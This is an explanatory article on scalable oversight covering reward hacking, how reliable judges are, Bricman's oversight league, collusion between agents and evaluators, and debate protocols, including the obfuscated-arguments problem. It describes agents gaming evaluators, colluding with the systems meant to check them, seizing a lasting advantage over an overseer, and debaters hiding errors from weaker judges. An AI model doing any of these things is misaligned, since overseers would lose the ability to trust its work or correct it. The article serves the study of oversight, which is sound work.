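# Scalable oversight with evaluators that are themselves active agents

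## How AI systems are scored in training and what makes an evaluator active

Developers train modern AI systems partly by reward. The system attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and training adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. The evaluator can be a formula, a set of software tests, a trained model, a person, or a mix of these. The system in training is the agent, which many papers call the policy. This works as long as a high score means good work. That gets harder to ensure as agents grow more capable, because their work becomes harder to check and they get better at finding answers that score well without being good. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise such systems. One family of proposals replaces an evaluator that stays the same throughout training with one that learns, considers objections or investigates.

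### Learning from a score

Training by score is called reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, without anyone programming the rule, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm, because those actions earned points. In this textbook setting, the reward is a fixed part of the environment that the designer does not adjust.

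In training, a language model receives a prompt, writes an answer, and usually gets one score for the whole answer. That score is hard to obtain for something like an explanation of opportunity cost, because no instrument measures clarity the way a thermometer measures temperature.

The best-known solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the agent is then trained to increase that score. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying far from the agent's starting behaviour, to limit how strongly the agent optimizes for the reward model's score.

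Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judges with an AI judge. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Random errors tend to average out over many examples, but an agent can learn to exploit an error that the judge makes every time.

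A short program can score an agent's work on some tasks without anyone's judgment. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, the program compares the agent's answer with the correct one, 77, and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. If the task is to write code, the program runs the agent's code on inputs with known outputs. Training an agent on such scores is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

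### The score and the goal

In all these methods, the score is a proxy for an answer's true worth to the developers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as that true worth minus the score. Training can only optimize the score. In RLHF, the gap opens because a single number has to represent many different human wishes. In RLAIF, the score inherits the judging model's blind spots. RLVR looks safer, and Lambert considers it robust enough that most developers do without a reward model there. Wang and colleagues are less sure, because a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

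Reward hacking, or gaming the evaluator, means scoring well while failing at what the designers wanted the evaluator to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If the designer rewards bleach use because cleaning offices takes a lot of bleach, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The second case is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

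Reward hacking differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. A robot that pours away bleach will do so in every new office and score well in each, because the measure itself is flawed. Reward hacking also doesn't require any intention to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, took this position on tests of AI models in 2025, saying that a loophole spoils the measurement if using it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood about the rules.

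The term scalable oversight comes from the same 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who used it for the problem of training an AI system when evaluating its work properly takes too long to do every time. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. Training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass those by hiding the mess. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting the agent see its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and learn from those which quick checks to trust, and when. In this setup, the supervisor can tell good work from bad, given enough time.

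Later writers apply the term to a harder situation, where extra time may not be enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the problem as reliably supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluator. In this sense, scalable oversight covers methods for supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided.

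### Four ways to grade one solution

Suppose an agent is asked to find every real number x for which √(x + 6) = x, and a judge, either a model or a person, gives the verdict that becomes the agent's reward. The agent squares both sides, rearranges to x² − x − 6 = 0, factorises this as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0 and answers 3 and −2. Every line looks tidy, but the answer is wrong because squaring introduced a false solution. Putting −2 into the original equation gives 2 on the left and −2 on the right. With an answer key, the judge would catch the mistake, but suppose the judge has none, as with a research problem that nobody has solved.

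A fixed judge reads the solution and gives a verdict. It does not change while the agent trains against it, and it gathers no evidence beyond the solution, though it may be a large model that reasons for pages before it decides. If it tends to pass clean-looking algebra, it will do so throughout training, and the agent has the whole run to discover this. The standard RLHF recipe for language models uses a fixed judge, since developers finish the reward model before they train the agent against it. Amodei and colleagues list a reward function trained in advance among the possible defences against reward hacking, because an agent cannot influence an evaluator that has stopped learning. They also note the drawback that the evaluator can learn nothing more.

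Developers can instead collect the agent's latest solutions during training, establish which are right, and retrain the judge on them. After a batch of careless squarings, the judge learns to mark them down. The agent may then turn to another error, such as dividing both sides by an expression that could be zero, which the next round of retraining has to address. In the 2017 Atari-playing system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which introduced RLHF in its modern form, the reward predictor already kept learning from human comparisons while the agent trained. Retraining requires correct verdicts, known as the ground truth, which developers lack on the hardest problems. Wang and colleagues also worry that a judge and an agent that adapt to each other may come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

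A judge can also get help from a critic, a model that looks for faults in the agent's answer and reports them. Here the critic would report that −2 fails in the original equation, and the judge would only have to check one substitution, which is much less work than finding the error. But the judge must also deal with critics that object to sound steps. Debate extends this idea by having two AI systems argue before the judge, each rewarded for winning.

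The judge can also investigate for itself. It might substitute both answers into the equation, run a program that compares the two sides, or ask the agent why squaring is safe in this case. The judge then has evidence beyond what the agent chose to present. Running a calculation is better protection than asking a question, because the agent writes the reply and has an interest in how the judge interprets it.

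An evaluator is active if it learns during training, hears from an opponent of the agent, or gathers its own evidence, and developers can combine these. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that the agent may be powerful while its reward function is static and cannot respond to attempts to game it. The paper proposes making the reward function an agent too, one that might search for situations that the trained system rates highly and a human would rate low. This checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks "in a somewhat subtle sense", which the paper does not define.

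### How reliable is a judge?

Researchers measure a judge's reliability by testing it on solutions they already know to be right or wrong. They withhold this ground truth from the judge and count how many solutions of each kind it accepts. For example, if 60 of 100 solutions are right, the judge might accept 54 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
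| Right solutions | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong solutions | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The 20 wrong solutions the judge accepts are false positives, and the 6 right ones it rejects are false negatives. In training, a false positive rewards the agent for bad work, and a false negative withholds reward for good work.

The judge gives the correct verdict 74 times out of 100, an accuracy of 74%. Accepting every one of the same solutions would already give an accuracy of 60%.

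The F1 score is computed separately for each kind of verdict. The judge accepts 74 solutions, of which 54 are right, so its precision on acceptances is 0.73. It accepts 54 of the 60 right solutions, so its recall is 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either number is low, and here it is 0.81. For rejections, precision is 20/26 and recall is 20/40, which gives an F1 of 0.61. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, here 0.71. It weights the judge's handling of right and wrong solutions equally, however many there are of each.

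The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells of the table in one formula. Multiply the two counts of correct verdicts, subtract the product of the two counts of errors, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(54 × 20 − 20 × 6) / √(74 × 26 × 60 × 40) = 960 / 2,149 ≈ 0.45

A Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 means the judge agrees perfectly with the ground truth, 0 means it does no better than chance, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer the MCC because accuracy and F1 can look inflated, especially when one class is much larger than the other, whereas the MCC is high only if the judge does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix.

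Now compare a lenient judge who accepts 59 of the 60 right solutions and 39 of the 40 wrong ones.

| Measure | First judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 60% |
| F1 for acceptances | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The lenient judge's verdicts carry almost no information, even though its F1 for acceptances is only slightly lower than the first judge's. Before any verdict, a solution has a 60% chance of being right. After the lenient judge accepts it, the chance is 59 in 98, or 60.2%. With the first judge, the chance rises to 73% after an acceptance and falls to 23% after a rejection. Accuracy can also make a lenient judge look good. If 95 of the 100 solutions were right, a judge who accepted every solution without reading it would be 95% accurate.

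An agent cannot learn much from such a judge either. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows why for a common training method in which the agent writes several answers to the same problem. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A right answer's average reward is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and a wrong answer's is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Subtracting the same group average from both leaves the gap between them unchanged, so before the division, the advantage of being right is the difference between the two rates, known as Youden's J. J is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for the first judge and 0.983 − 0.975, or about 0.008, for the lenient one. After the division, a right answer scores on average 0.91 more than a wrong one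 under the first judge and 0.06 more under the lenient judge.

When J is exactly zero, the agent drifts without improving, however many answers it writes. When J is negative, training makes the agent worse. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, errors slow learning when J is positive but do not change the final result.

That result depends on treating all wrong solutions alike. Suppose the first judge's 20 false positives are all careless squarings, which it accepts every time, and the 20 wrong solutions it catches are arithmetic slips. Right solutions then pass 90% of the time and careless squarings pass 100% of the time. An agent that can produce either earns the most reward by squaring carelessly, so training will lead it to do that, even though the judge began with a coefficient of 0.45 and a J well above zero. The old figures then no longer describe the judge's performance,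 because the agent has stopped writing the kind of solutions the researchers used to measure the judge.

Researchers disagree about how to stop agents from gaming their evaluators. Some would retrain the evaluator alongside the agent, some would let a weaker judge hear both sides of an argument, and some want an overseer that finds out what the agent knows. Others expect better evaluators only to delay the gaming. They disagree about whether an agent, given enough training, will game every fixed evaluator, and how soon. They also disagree about whether an active evaluator can improve as fast as the agent does, and how much less capable than the agent an evaluator can be before its verdicts become useless.

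## The case for an evaluator that learns alongside the agent

If agents learn to exploit a fixed evaluator, one response is to keep training the evaluator too. Paul Bricman proposed such a scheme, the oversight league, in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a 2022 collection of ideas written at Refine, a research programme hosted by the AI safety company Conjecture. In a league, the agent and the evaluator train by competing against each other, and the evaluator gets extra training meant to keep it slightly ahead. The proposal offers arguments and analogies but no experiments.

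### Five assumptions and what follows from them

Bricman lists the assumptions behind the proposal:

1. Developers are unlikely to write down human values exactly before they deploy AI systems powerful enough to transform society. The best they will have is an evaluator that approximates those values.
2. An agent above some level of capability can game any fixed evaluator. More generally, an agent that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually game it.
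3. Human evaluators cannot improve at an arbitrarily high rate, so a capable enough agent will eventually game them as well.
4. An agent can learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it, but only within a fairly small range of leads.
5. Even a minor lead for the agent is catastrophic, because the agent can use the opening to make its advantage permanent without the evaluator noticing.

The evaluator's lead is its capability minus the agent's, measured on the same scale. The evaluator only approximates human values, so it makes errors, and the agent can exploit them once the lead is gone. If a fixed evaluator starts 10 points ahead and the agent gains 3 points a round, the agent passes it in the fourth round. If the evaluator gains 2 points a round, the lead lasts ten rounds. Only an evaluator that gains at least 3 points a round keeps its lead for as long as training continues. Matching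 the agent's gains on average isn't enough, because losing the lead even once is fatal. People can't sustain that pace, so the evaluator has to be automated. Developers can't avoid the need for continued improvement by starting with an enormous lead, because the agent would then have nothing to learn from.

The conclusion depends on training having no fixed end. If developers knew how capable the agent would be when training stopped, they could use a fixed evaluator strong enough for that level, provided the agent could still learn from it. Bricman also defines an evaluator's capability as its ability to prevent gaming, so part of the argument is true by definition, namely that an agent that outpaces this ability will game the evaluator. The substantive claim is that real agents can become capable enough to game any fixed evaluator, which experiments can test.

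### How the league trains both sides

People supply a fixed set of examples of good behaviour or good outcomes. The evaluator learns to distinguish these from the agent's own output, and its score is the agent's reward. As the agent improves, its output becomes harder to tell from the good examples. The evaluator can be retrained without new ground-truth labels because it treats everything the agent produces as a negative example.

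Both sides train against the latest version of their opponent. But while the algebra judge is learning to catch divisions by zero, it may forget how to catch careless squarings. Bricman therefore also trains both sides against a mixture of their opponent's past versions, so that the judge still catches old tricks and the agent keeps looking for weaknesses that persist.

Only the evaluator's training takes future learning into account. Before changing the evaluator, the system simulates several further rounds of learning by both the evaluator and the agent, then works backwards through them to find a change that the agent can't easily counter. Running a more advanced version of the agent is itself risky, so Bricman would do it in an isolated environment.

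Two more signals are only for the evaluator. Adversarial robustness training searches for the small alteration to an example that most changes the evaluator's verdict, such as a change to a few pixels that no person would notice. The evaluator then trains on the altered example. Some versions provide a mathematical bound on how badly an alteration of a given size can mislead the evaluator.

"Contrastive dreaming", which Bricman believed to be new, allows large alterations. It searches for the input the evaluator rates most highly, then trains the evaluator to treat that input as bad. It is inspired by DeepDream, which alters a picture to maximize an image classifier's score for "dog". The result is full of dog faces but looks nothing like a dog. Training an evaluator on such pictures as counterexamples should make it better at recognizing real dogs. This works while the top-rated input is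 absurd, but a good evaluator might give its top rating to something excellent, and the method would then train it to rate that input poorly.

### What AlphaStar and image generators lend to the idea

The league comes from AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Such systems usually train by playing against themselves, but they can then forget how to beat their older versions (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019). For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that keeps learning to beat its latest self goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

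Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a population of agents called the league. Main agents tried to beat every other player in it. Main exploiters played only the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the population. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 distinct players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

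Smaller experiments suggest that the extra opponents improved training. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Playing against past opponents also helped prevent forgetting. Vinyals and colleagues tracked each agent's lowest win rate against its own earlier versions. This averaged 46% under plain self-play and 71% when half the games were against past opponents, with harder opponents chosen more often.

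That is decent evidence for training against past versions. It is weaker evidence for oversight, because StarCraft has rules that settle who won. An oversight league can record whether the evaluator told the agent's work from the human examples, but that doesn't establish whether the work was good. AlphaStar's main agents also improved by repeatedly losing to exploiters. If even a brief lead for the agent is catastrophic, an evaluator can't safely learn this way unless the agent wins only inside a sandbox and developers can restore an earlier version. Bricman mentions such a rollback as a possibility if the fifth assumption turns out to be too strict.

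The tests against humans were also less demanding than what an evaluator would face, because an agent in training can try the same evaluator again and again. AlphaStar played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. Even so, Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, could spot some weaknesses.

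Bricman's other model is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network estimates the probability that an image is real. If a certain kind of image makes up 3% of the real images and 1% of the generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives images of that kind a 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 75% probability of being real. The generator learns to make more of them. Once its output matches the real distribution, the best possible discriminator assigns every image a probability of one half, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) recounts.

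Bricman argues that two unequal learners can train each other, since GANs work at all. Researchers long thought this worked only within a narrow range of capability gaps. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) observed that if one network becomes much more powerful, the other stops getting a useful learning signal. More recently, in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) dispute that GANs are hard to train and give a training objective that provably converges, though only from a starting point close enough to a solution.

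GAN training, however, continues until the evaluator, called the discriminator, can do no better than guess, as *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) describes it. Even then, the generated images may have little variety, because even the best discriminator of limited size can fail to detect this. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) reports a crude test in which the variety of generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when a discriminator of limited power finds no difference between two distributions, they may really be close or the discriminator may be too weak to tell them apart. Developers face the same ambiguity when an evaluator stops finding faults.

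The look-ahead also comes from GANs, where it helped the generator rather than the discriminator. Metz and colleagues let the generator anticipate how the discriminator would respond over its next few updates. On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, and with a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator covered about 31 kinds without look-ahead and 327 with ten steps of it. They warned that their reason for doing this does not apply to the discriminator, which already tended to overpower the generator. The GAN results therefore don't show that Bricman's version works, but it might, since look-ahead for both players is known to reach a stable outcome in simple games where ordinary learning fails.

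### Does capability lie on one scale?

The arithmetic about leads works only if agents and evaluators can be ranked on a single scale. A reader of the proposal offered a counterexample in which an agent can game a very strong evaluator but not a crude one whose only rule is to reject anything with that agent's source code. Almost every other agent can game the crude evaluator. Bricman conceded that the single-scale assumption was probably the most fragile of the five, but wondered whether training would ever produce such an evaluator.

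The counterexample is contrived, but StarCraft has a natural one. DeepMind built the league because strategies can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the players can't be ranked. If oversight is similar, an evaluator's lead can vary from skill to skill. An evaluator that is ahead in chemistry, law and programming can still lose to an agent that is slightly better at statistics, because the agent needs only one weakness to exploit. Bricman accepts that specialised abilities would make it hard to keep the evaluator ahead in every area.

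### An unbeaten evaluator can measure the wrong thing

Two readers questioned whether the evaluator would measure what people want, even if it did stay ahead. One worried that the league would train a capable agent to pursue a goal that happens to be easy to measure. The other pointed out that many end points may fit the starting examples equally well, and that nothing obviously steers the process to the right one.

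If every starting example is both true and confidently written, the evaluator could fit them equally well by learning "true" or "sounds true". Confident falsehoods labelled as bad would separate the two. The league will probably produce some, but it labels everything the agent writes as bad, including correct answers. Taken literally, this scheme trains the evaluator to recognise work that resembles the human examples. That resemblance may be a fair stand-in for quality while the agent is worse than people, but it's a poor one for an agent whose best work doesn't resemble anything people have done.

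Bricman replied that the agent keeps supplying subtler bad examples, which narrows down what the evaluator can have learned. Bricman saw GANs as evidence both for and against this, since their images come much closer to real ones than anyone could specify by hand but still contain artefacts. Bricman was not sure that this pressure would lead the evaluator all the way to human preferences, and agreed that never consulting people is a serious shortcoming in an evaluator.

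In a later post, *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers*, Bricman (2022) proposes a partial check: resample the starting examples, train a separate evaluator on each sample and compare the results. If the evaluators disagree widely, the examples aren't enough to determine what an evaluator learns. Agreement would be weaker evidence, as Bricman recognises, because the evaluators could all be wrong in the same way.

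### Could the two sides collude?

The agent's reward comes from the evaluator, so collusion between them would undermine the oversight. Bricman answers that the league is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two have no incentive to collude. This holds if the game really is zero-sum, but Bricman also says that the evaluator's objective does not depend entirely on the agent, and the evaluator's private training signals have no matching loss on the agent's side. Both sides should also gain when good work is correctly accepted, but a strictly zero-sum league would reward the evaluator for rejecting it.

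Deals become possible once both sides can gain. In Paul Christiano's example from *On heterogeneous objectives*, two agents each have a chance every day to steal a cookie worth 1 point. If the other agent blocks the theft, the blocker gains 1 point and the thief loses 2. On any single day, an agent scores more by blocking. Over many days, both score more if each lets the other steal for as long as the other does the same.

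Christiano nonetheless doubts that systems trained by today's methods would strike such deals. Gradient descent adjusts a model to do better on the cases in front of it and does not reward it for influencing which cases come next. For convex problems, which have no false optima, a theorem guarantees that over many rounds the learner does almost as well as any fixed alternative would have done on the same cases. This would rule out an evaluator that kept passing bad work as a favour, because one that caught the bad work would do better. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem does not cover it, and Christiano allows that training could produce a system that itself looks for deals.

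The evaluator's look-ahead weakens this protection because it gives the evaluator credit for how its verdicts change the agent later. The evaluator could therefore gain by steering the agent towards mistakes that are easy to recognise, which would make the evaluator look more accurate without improving the agent's work.

Research in economics also suggests that the learning method matters. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes collusion that arises from the learning process, without any communication. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that some learners do not collude, even when nobody forbids it. If two sellers compete on price and each consistently avoids any option that its experience shows is worse than another, they end up at the competitive price. That proof covers price competition, so a league would need its own version.

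Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how to set rewards so that AI agents with unknown biases discipline each other. In one model, two agents know the right answer, a number θ, and each chooses a number. The human wants both to choose θ, but the agents prefer θ + b₁ and θ + b₂. Simply penalising disagreement might make them agree on a wrong answer. The authors instead design rewards that use the size of the disagreement to infer both biases and correct for them. The agents then choose

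θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁) and θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁),

where the designer can make η as small as desired. With biases of +2 and −2 and η = 0.1, each agent misses by 0.2 instead of 2.

But the designer must know a curve that links the biases, so that one determines the other, and the biases must pull in opposite directions. If the designer assumes that they are equal and opposite, the rewards reduce to a penalty on squared disagreement. Solving the same equations for other pairs of biases shows that, for small η, both agents end up close to θ plus the average of their biases. Biases of +2 and −1 leave them near θ + 0.5. If both biases are +2, both agents answer θ + 2, agree perfectly and incur no penalty. An agent and an evaluator that learned from each other could easily share a bias in this way. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the rewards when the biases follow no known curve.

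*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a related condition for a user who deals with several misaligned AI systems. Competition helps if some weighted average of the systems' goals is close to the user's own. Adding more systems that err in the same direction wouldn't achieve that.

Another model by Bergemann and colleagues is closer to an oversight league, because one system sets the other's reward. A monitor can see the acting system's bias but not the right answer, θ, and has its own bias, w. If the monitor may choose any reward, it steers the actor to θ + w. The human's loss is then w², or 0.01 when w = 0.1, whatever the actor's bias. If the monitor may only approve the actor or replace its answer with a fixed default, it would approve both an unbiased actor, for a loss of 0, and one with a bias of 0.3, for a loss of 0.09. Of these two arrangements,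 letting the monitor set rewards is better only if the chance of a biased actor exceeds one in nine.

The human can also limit the monitor to a menu of rewards that discourages misreporting. If the monitor misreports the actor's bias, the actor sometimes gives an extreme answer that the monitor likes even less than the correct one. If correct answers lie between 0 and 1, the extremes might be 1.8 and −0.8. The monitor therefore does best by reporting truthfully, and the actor gives the correct answer, θ. This works even if the human knows only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias, but it doesn't protect against honest mistakes. If the monitor underestimated the actor's bias by 0.05, the actor would answer 1.8 in 5% of cases. In a league, the evaluator would also have to keep measuring that bias, because it changes with every round of training.

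## The case for a weaker judge who hears both sides

An oversight league works only if the evaluator remains more capable than the agent. Debate is designed for a judge that is less capable than the systems it judges. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human, who rewards the one that gave the most true, useful information.

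Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. After training, developers can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

The case for a weaker judge rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a false statement against every objection, while the opponent needs to find and explain only one flaw. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought of the passport, but can follow each point once a debater raises it. Whether lying is harder depends on the setting, and Irving and colleagues treat the claim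 as something to test.

One small test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then an honest debater and a liar, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns choosing the pixels. On 88.9% of the pictures, the honest debater won no matter which wrong digit the liar defended. Neither debater could fake a pixel, though, and both searched for good moves with full access to the judge instead of learning to debate.

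### Checking 1,024 numbers in ten steps

Suppose Alice claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,207. The real total is 51,200, and the judge doesn't have time to do all 1,023 additions.

1. Alice must give a total for each half of the list. She says 25,600 and 25,607, and the judge checks that these add up to 51,207.
2. Bob picks the half he disputes, here the second.
3. Alice splits her total for that half between two groups of 256 numbers, Bob picks one of them, and they continue with groups of 128, 64 and so on.
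4. After ten steps, one number is left. Alice says that the 700th number on the list is 48. The judge looks it up, finds 41, and Bob wins.

Two true figures can't add up to a false total, so if Alice's total is false, at least one of her two figures is false at every step, and Bob can always pick a false one. If her total is right, she can give true figures at every step, and Bob loses whatever he picks. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number. Bob has more to do, because he can't know which half to dispute without adding up the numbers himself.

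### What a weak judge can decide in theory

Doubling the list adds only one step for the judge. A list of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 10³⁰, would take a hundred steps, as long as the judge could work out any single entry on request. Irving and colleagues' main theoretical result generalises this by showing that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For a question of length n = 100 symbols, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to be practical. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out which player can force a win in a game of Go with a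 limited number of moves.

On its own, a polynomial-time judge can decide only the problems in the class P. If one AI system may present a solution, the judge can also decide problems in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Letting Bob reply extends the range further, because Alice now needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further exchange extends this condition, so that there must be a statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on. Any problem in PSPACE can be written as a polynomially long chain of this kind with a quick check at the end, and the debate follows that chain.

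Optimal play means that each debater makes the best possible statement, however much computation it takes to find. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, Bob would have to know totals that no computer could add up. The result also assumes that the judge applies the right test without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. It gives a reason to think that the debaters' abilities, and not the judge's, could set the limit.

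### Errors that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in debates between people could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, let N be the product of two large secret primes, and divide the possible divisors, from 2 up to the square root of N, into 1,024 ranges. Each of the 1,024 numbers on the list now counts the prime factors of N in one range, so one number is 1 and the rest are 0. Alice claims the total is 0, which would make N prime. Both debaters know she is wrong, because a quick test shows that N isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors.

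Alice says that each half of the list adds up to 0. Bob knows that one of these figures is false, but he can't tell which one without locating the smaller factor, and there is no publicly known way to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer. If he guesses at every step, he reaches the false entry in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge checks an entry and finds that Alice is right. With a real cryptographic number, the halving would continue until the judge had a single possible divisor to try, and Bob's chances would be far worse.

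The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting Alice. If N is prime, an honest Alice can make the same argument with the same zeros, and a dishonest Bob can insist that it contains an error that he can't locate.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that factoring itself would defeat debate, since an honest debater might convince the judge that factors are unusually hard to find. Physics questions worried them more, because obfuscated arguments seemed possible for every one they had studied. To build one, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, this soon produces a collection of plausible false claims from which almost anything follows.

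Honest arguments on the same questions looked similar. They were also long, and one error among dozens of steps could make the whole argument fail. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems with a short proof that a polynomial-time checker can verify using random numbers. MA is therefore much closer to NP than PSPACE is.

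### Making Alice write everything out

One remedy is to forbid Alice to claim anything that she hasn't worked out in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The simplest has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole calculation or argument.
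2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier steps on which it depends.
3. The judge checks that step alone. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

For the original list of 1,024 numbers, Alice would write down the running total after each number. Bob would point out that her total goes up by 48 at the 700th number when it should go up by 41, and the judge would check one addition. Bob has to repeat the calculation to find the error, but this takes him no longer than an honest calculation would take Alice. If a person could verify the argument in T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

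Alice can't use the argument about factors under these rules. She would have to write out a trial division for every possible divisor, and by the time she finished, she would have found the factor.

People often disagree about whether a step is right, so a second version allows for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she wants to exclude one as flawed. She must state the probability that a human rater would call it flawed, say 75%. The debaters jointly generate a random number, so that neither controls it, and use it to decide whether the review treats the study as flawed. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

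This version assumes that if every such probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ, where K shouldn't grow with the length of the argument. The number of human verdicts needed is proportional to K², so it shouldn't grow with the argument's length either, but it is large. For K = 1, the formula in the proof gives about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step. Even then, a true claim is only guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, so developers would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, and a practical version might need far fewer verdicts.

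A harder condition is that there must be a complete argument that people could check and that Alice has the resources to write. An expert may know an answer from long experience but be unable to break it down into steps a layperson could verify. The same may be true of an AI system that has learned from millions of examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

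### Letting Bob be unsure

The other remedy keeps the short debate that follows a single line of argument, but Bob no longer has to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Alice a prover, who argues for an answer, and Bob an estimator, who only gives probabilities.

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
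2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The protocol works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the original claim. Alice gains in proportion to any mismatch with his earlier figure if she named its direction correctly, and loses in proportion if she didn't.
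4. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat the second and third steps for it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

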